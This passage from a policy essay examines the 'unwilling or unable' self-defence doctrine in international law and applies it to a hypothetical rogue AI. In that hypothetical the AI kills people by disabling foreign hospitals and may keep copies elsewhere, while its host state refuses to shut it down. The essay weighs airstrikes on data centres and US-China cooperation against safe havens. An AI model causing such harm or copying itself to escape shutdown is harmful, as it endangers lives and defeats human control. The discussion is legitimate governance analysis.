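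Terranova's *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies* traces the idea to 1837, when British forces entered the United States and burned the *Caroline*, a ship that was helping Canadian rebels. Britain later argued that an American militia had stood by while rebels fired on Canada. Israel and the United States used similar reasoning in the 1980s, with little support from other states, according to *Unwilling or Unable Test*.

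The United States has relied on the doctrine repeatedly since 2001. It cited the Taliban's refusal to hand over bin Laden as a reason for attacking Afghanistan, and defended the 2011 raid that killed him in Pakistan on similar grounds. In 2014 it told the UN that Syria "cannot and will not" confront the Islamic State, and several allies made the same argument when they joined the campaign there.

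Chachko and Deeks (2016), in *Which States Support the 'Unwilling and Unable' Test?*, sorted governments by what they had said and done.

| Position | States |
|---|---|
| Explicit support | United States, Britain, Germany, Netherlands, Czech Republic, Canada, Australia, Russia, Turkey, Israel |
| Implicit support | Belgium, Iran, South Africa |
| Opposition | Syria, Venezuela, Ecuador, Cuba, Brazil, Mexico |

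They classed others, including France and India, as ambiguous. Their list probably overstates support, because a government counted as a supporter if it had invoked the doctrine even once. Russia invoked it in 2002 against Chechen fighters in Georgia, but in 2014 it said that strikes in Syria needed Syria's consent or the Security Council's approval. Opinio Juris' *The Absence of Practice Supporting the “Unwilling or Unable” Test* (2015) had already criticised Deeks for counting Arab states that joined the strikes, even though the Arab League had rejected the test. Brunnée and Toope, in *Self-Defence Against Non-State Actors*, conclude that support is too narrow and inconsistent to have changed the law.

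Most governments have taken no public position. Mexico (2025) argues that their silence is not consent, partly because they often do not learn of the letters in which states report acts of self-defence to the Security Council. It counted at least 78 invocations of Article 51 since 2021, and complained that a few states, all of which had used the doctrine, were stopping a UN committee from discussing it. Mexico's *Chair’s summary of the Arria-formula meeting of the Security Council* (2021) reported that 33 other states spoke at an informal debate in February 2021 and reached no common view. Just Security's *Self-Defense Against Non-State Actors* (2021) reported that the United States bombed Iraqi militias in Syria the day after the debate.

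### The legal objections

The International Court of Justice has generally required a link between the armed attack and the state on whose territory the victim state wants to use force. The "unwilling or unable" doctrine removes that requirement and lets the victim state decide whether the other government has done enough. Neither "unwilling" nor "unable" has an agreed definition.

Israel's attack on Hamas officials in Doha in September 2025 showed how broadly the phrase "unwilling or unable" can be interpreted. Dadkhah Aseman and Bagherzadeh (2026) point out in *The Unwilling or Unable Doctrine and the Doha Strike* that Qatar had a functioning government and was mediating between Israel and Hamas. If hosting one side's negotiators counts as sheltering terrorists, fewer states will agree to mediate.

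Supporters ask what else a threatened government should do. John Bellinger, then the US State Department's legal adviser, asked this in 2006 about a country that would not act against bin Laden. The question is fair when an attack is imminent and the host refuses all help, but it is much less persuasive when the host would accept help.

Terranova, who writes about armed groups that use AI as a weapon, would drop the word "unable" from the "unwilling or unable" test. A state could then use force only if the host state refused both to deal with the threat and to accept enough help. Terranova argues that the poorest countries would otherwise be the most exposed, because they are the least able to stop AI-enabled attacks from their territory. The change would make sense for rogue AI too, because even a rich country might be unable to remove a rogue AI without help.

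### Bombing a data centre

Suppose a rogue AI has caused deaths by disabling foreign hospitals, and the government of the country where it is running refuses to switch it off. Other governments might consider destroying the data centre from the air. In 2023 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that governments should be willing to do this to enforce a ban on training powerful AI.

States claiming self-defence would first have to show that there had been an armed attack. Terranova notes that few cyberattacks, if any, have met that standard. Deaths in hospitals might meet it, but the doctrine developed for groups of people who meant to attack. In a 2003 case between Iran and the United States, the International Court of Justice considered whether the alleged attacks had been aimed at the United States. A court might not treat unintended harm as an armed attack.

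Force must also be necessary and proportionate. If the AI had copies elsewhere, bombing one building would kill people and disconnect innocent customers without removing the threat.

The attacking government would also need good evidence that the AI caused the harm, that it was running in the targeted building, that it would still be there when the bombs fell, and that the host government knew and had refused to act. If officials were 90 per cent sure of each of these four points, and the points were independent, they would be only 66 per cent sure of all four (0.9⁴).

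In August 1998, the United States destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies. It said a soil sample contained an ingredient of nerve gas. The factory had made much of Sudan's medicine, and outside experts and some American officials later doubted the evidence. Finding a program inside a data centre would be even harder, because satellite images cannot show what software a computer is running.

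If the host had nuclear weapons, a mistake could be catastrophic. In May 2025 India struck what it called terrorist sites in Pakistan after gunmen killed 26 people in Kashmir. Pakistan, which denied involvement in the killings, retaliated, and the two nuclear powers fought for four days before agreeing to a ceasefire.

Suppose that bombing a data centre had a 50 per cent chance of stopping the AI and a 1 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war that would kill 100 million people. The expected death toll from war would be one million, so the attack would make sense only if the AI was otherwise likely to kill more than two million. Few rogue AIs would justify that risk. In practice, governments could use the doctrine mainly against weak states, which are also the ones most likely to need help and accept it.

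### What American and Chinese experts thought feasible

The United States and China could try to prevent safe havens for rogue AI. Since October 2019, the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security. Four participants wrote essays for Brookings, and their proposals are also relevant to where a rogue AI might run.

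Chan, on the American side, thinks the two countries could agree on common safety guidelines for their models, so that criminals could not choose the least restricted one. Chan also proposes emergency lines, in case an attacker frames the other country. Michael O'Hanlon supports basic safety standards but expects AI to be harder to regulate than nuclear weapons, because computers lack a large, distinctive physical footprint. To reduce the rivalry between the major powers, O'Hanlon urges China and Taiwan to find a formula for coexistence, but cooperation may be decades away if it has to wait for that.

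Qi Haotian, on the Chinese side, thinks cooperation is feasible if it targets specific dangers, such as attacks on hospitals or banks, and does not hold back developing countries. Qi also wants the two powers to help poorer countries strengthen their regulators. Zheng thinks an agreement between two countries would not be enough, because offenders would move to the least regulated systems elsewhere. Zheng would start with a few shared red lines and then extend them through the UN. Zheng cites as a precedent the two presidents' 2024 agreement in Lima that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but accepts that it was largely symbolic.

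The Chinese authors emphasize the UN and developing countries more than the Americans do. Washington's resistance to global governance makes Zheng's UN plan unlikely for now, but emergency teams in poorer countries could be trained and equipped without creating a new global body or requiring either power to reveal its models. A country that refused to cooperate would be harder to deal with, and American chip restrictions would put much less pressure on it if China kept supplying it.
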